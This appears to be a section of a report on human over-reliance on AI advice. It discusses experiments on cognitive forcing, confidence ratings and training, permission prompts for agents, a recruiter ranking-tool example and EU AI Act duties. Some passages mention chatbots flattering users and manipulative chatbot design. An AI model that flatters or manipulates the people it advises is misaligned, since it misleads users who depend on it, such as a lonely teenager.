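Users have to remember their training when they later make a decision. A product can also prompt them as they decide, and several experiments have tested ways to do this.

One way to reduce over-reliance is to ask users for their own answer before showing them the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that such interruptions work more reliably than explanations when people make a single decision. But the paper also cites a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent, in which three different interruptions failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The failure was greatest among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help.

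In five studies with 731 people, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For the ranking tool, a long argument about why an applicant scored 41 would probably not help much, but printing the sentence the tool based its remark on would let the recruiter check it in seconds.

The kind of question users are asked before they accept an AI's work also affects how much they over-rely on it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people did writing tasks in which an AI proposed a plan and a draft. Before accepting the draft, some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance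 most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both questions was no improvement and may have been worse.

People preferred the question about changing a step and considered it more helpful, although it worked less well. Ghosh and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the interruptions that best reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. A company that chose its safeguards by user satisfaction could therefore discard the most effective one.

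A third approach is to show users how certain an answer is. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors. The doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. Each rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families.

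Doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). All the doctors had already trained in using language models, for at least ten hours according to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, which suggests that training alone had left room for improvement. The true effect could be quite small, though, and if the three models shared ChatGPT's mistake, the doctor would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

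Training needs to help users tell when to rely on a model's advice, as well as reduce over-reliance. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic and estimation questions alone, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. Each of the three measures tested made people accept less wrong advice, but they generally did not improve people's ability to tell when to rely on the model. In some situations, people became more confident after judging the advice wrongly.

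Slowing people down can have the same drawback. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, students who took longer to decide accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more of the correct advice. The researchers did not control how long anyone took, so the students may simply have spent longer on puzzles where they disagreed with ChatGPT.

A pause is most justified before an action that cannot be undone. Even then, evidence from coding agents suggests that people stop paying attention if approval requests come too often, and some turn them off. The ranking tool should therefore interrupt recruiters before it sends rejections, but not before it opens a file. It could also hold the rejection emails for half an hour so that a recruiter can cancel them.

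The following estimates assume that a recruiter handles 400 applications, needs 30 seconds to form an independent judgement and takes 20 seconds to answer a permission request. They also assume that the tool takes 100 actions a week, five of which send email.

| Measure | Time it costs the recruiter | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement before every score | 200 minutes | Recruiters may enter a random number to see the score. |
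| Own judgement for a sample of 40 | 20 minutes | Easier to accept, but it leaves 360 applications without this check. |
| Certainty rating beside each score | Almost none | Recruiters may stop reading applications with a green light. |
| Permission for every action | 33 minutes a week | Recruiters approve without looking or turn requests off. |
| Permission only before sending email | Under 2 minutes a week | Recruiters are more likely to read a rare request. |
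| Half-hour delay before sending | None unless they cancel | Applicants hear slightly later. |

Asking recruiters for a judgement on every application takes most of the time the tool was supposed to save. Asking for judgements on a sample takes less time and also lets the company measure how often the tool and the recruiter disagree when neither has influenced the other.

### Products that nobody teaches people to use

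Someone who uses a chatbot at home has no employer to arrange training, and Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires the chatbot's provider to prepare only its own staff and others acting for it. Consumers depend on the product itself, schools and public information campaigns for instruction.

Schools could reach many young users, and the French workshop gives some reason to think a two-hour lesson can help. But Clerc and colleagues did not try to teach pupils to detect flattery, check facts against outside sources or decide when not to use AI, which are the skills that would matter most to a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot every night.

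Adults are harder to reach. A provider could show a lesson when someone opens an account, but if hospital employees close a training page within ten seconds, customers at home are unlikely to study one. The lesson would also come long before they need it, since a man who signs up for help with a spreadsheet may not ask about a quarrel with his sister until a year later.

A provider can build the advice into the chat itself. When the man asks whether he was right, the chatbot could first ask how his sister would describe the argument. Similar questions worked in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, so this one might help here, but that is a guess. According to *AI Watchdog*, no known study has tested such interruptions against manipulative design in long conversations. A standard reminder that the advice comes from an AI is not a promising substitute, since Cheng and colleagues found that it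 did not protect people from flattery.

The provider therefore has to make the product reasonably safe for someone who has learned nothing about it. People in acute distress also have difficulty applying even good training.

### Whether training shifts the blame

Critics can object that training protects companies more than it protects people. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions. If the manual requires recruiters to read every application and one is rejected unread, the software company can blame the chain, and the chain can produce the recruiter's training certificate. Neither response changes the screen that made it so easy to reject applications without reading them.

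The Act answers much of this objection. Article 9 puts design before training, so a provider cannot choose training just because it is cheaper. The instructions can also be used against the company, because Article 13 requires them to describe known risks from foreseeable misuse. A warning about unread rejections is therefore evidence that the company expected them.

The chain is also responsible for giving recruiters the support they need. A recruiter with four hours for 400 applications has 36 seconds for each. No course can teach someone to read them all properly in that time, and blaming the recruiter would leave the next one with the same workload.

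The objection is strongest for products outside the high-risk class, because these protections do not cover them. A company that sells such a product can put a warning in its manual and leave the design unchanged without breaching Article 9.

Recruiters still need training on which data to keep out of the tool and where to report a false remark, but how the chain responds to the results matters more. If a third of trained recruiters still reject applicants without reading their applications, the likely cause is the screen or the workload, and the company should correct that. The chain can fairly hold a prejudiced recruiter responsible for telling the tool to mark down long careers, but if it also punishes recruiters who believed a false remark and later reported it, fewer will report the next one.
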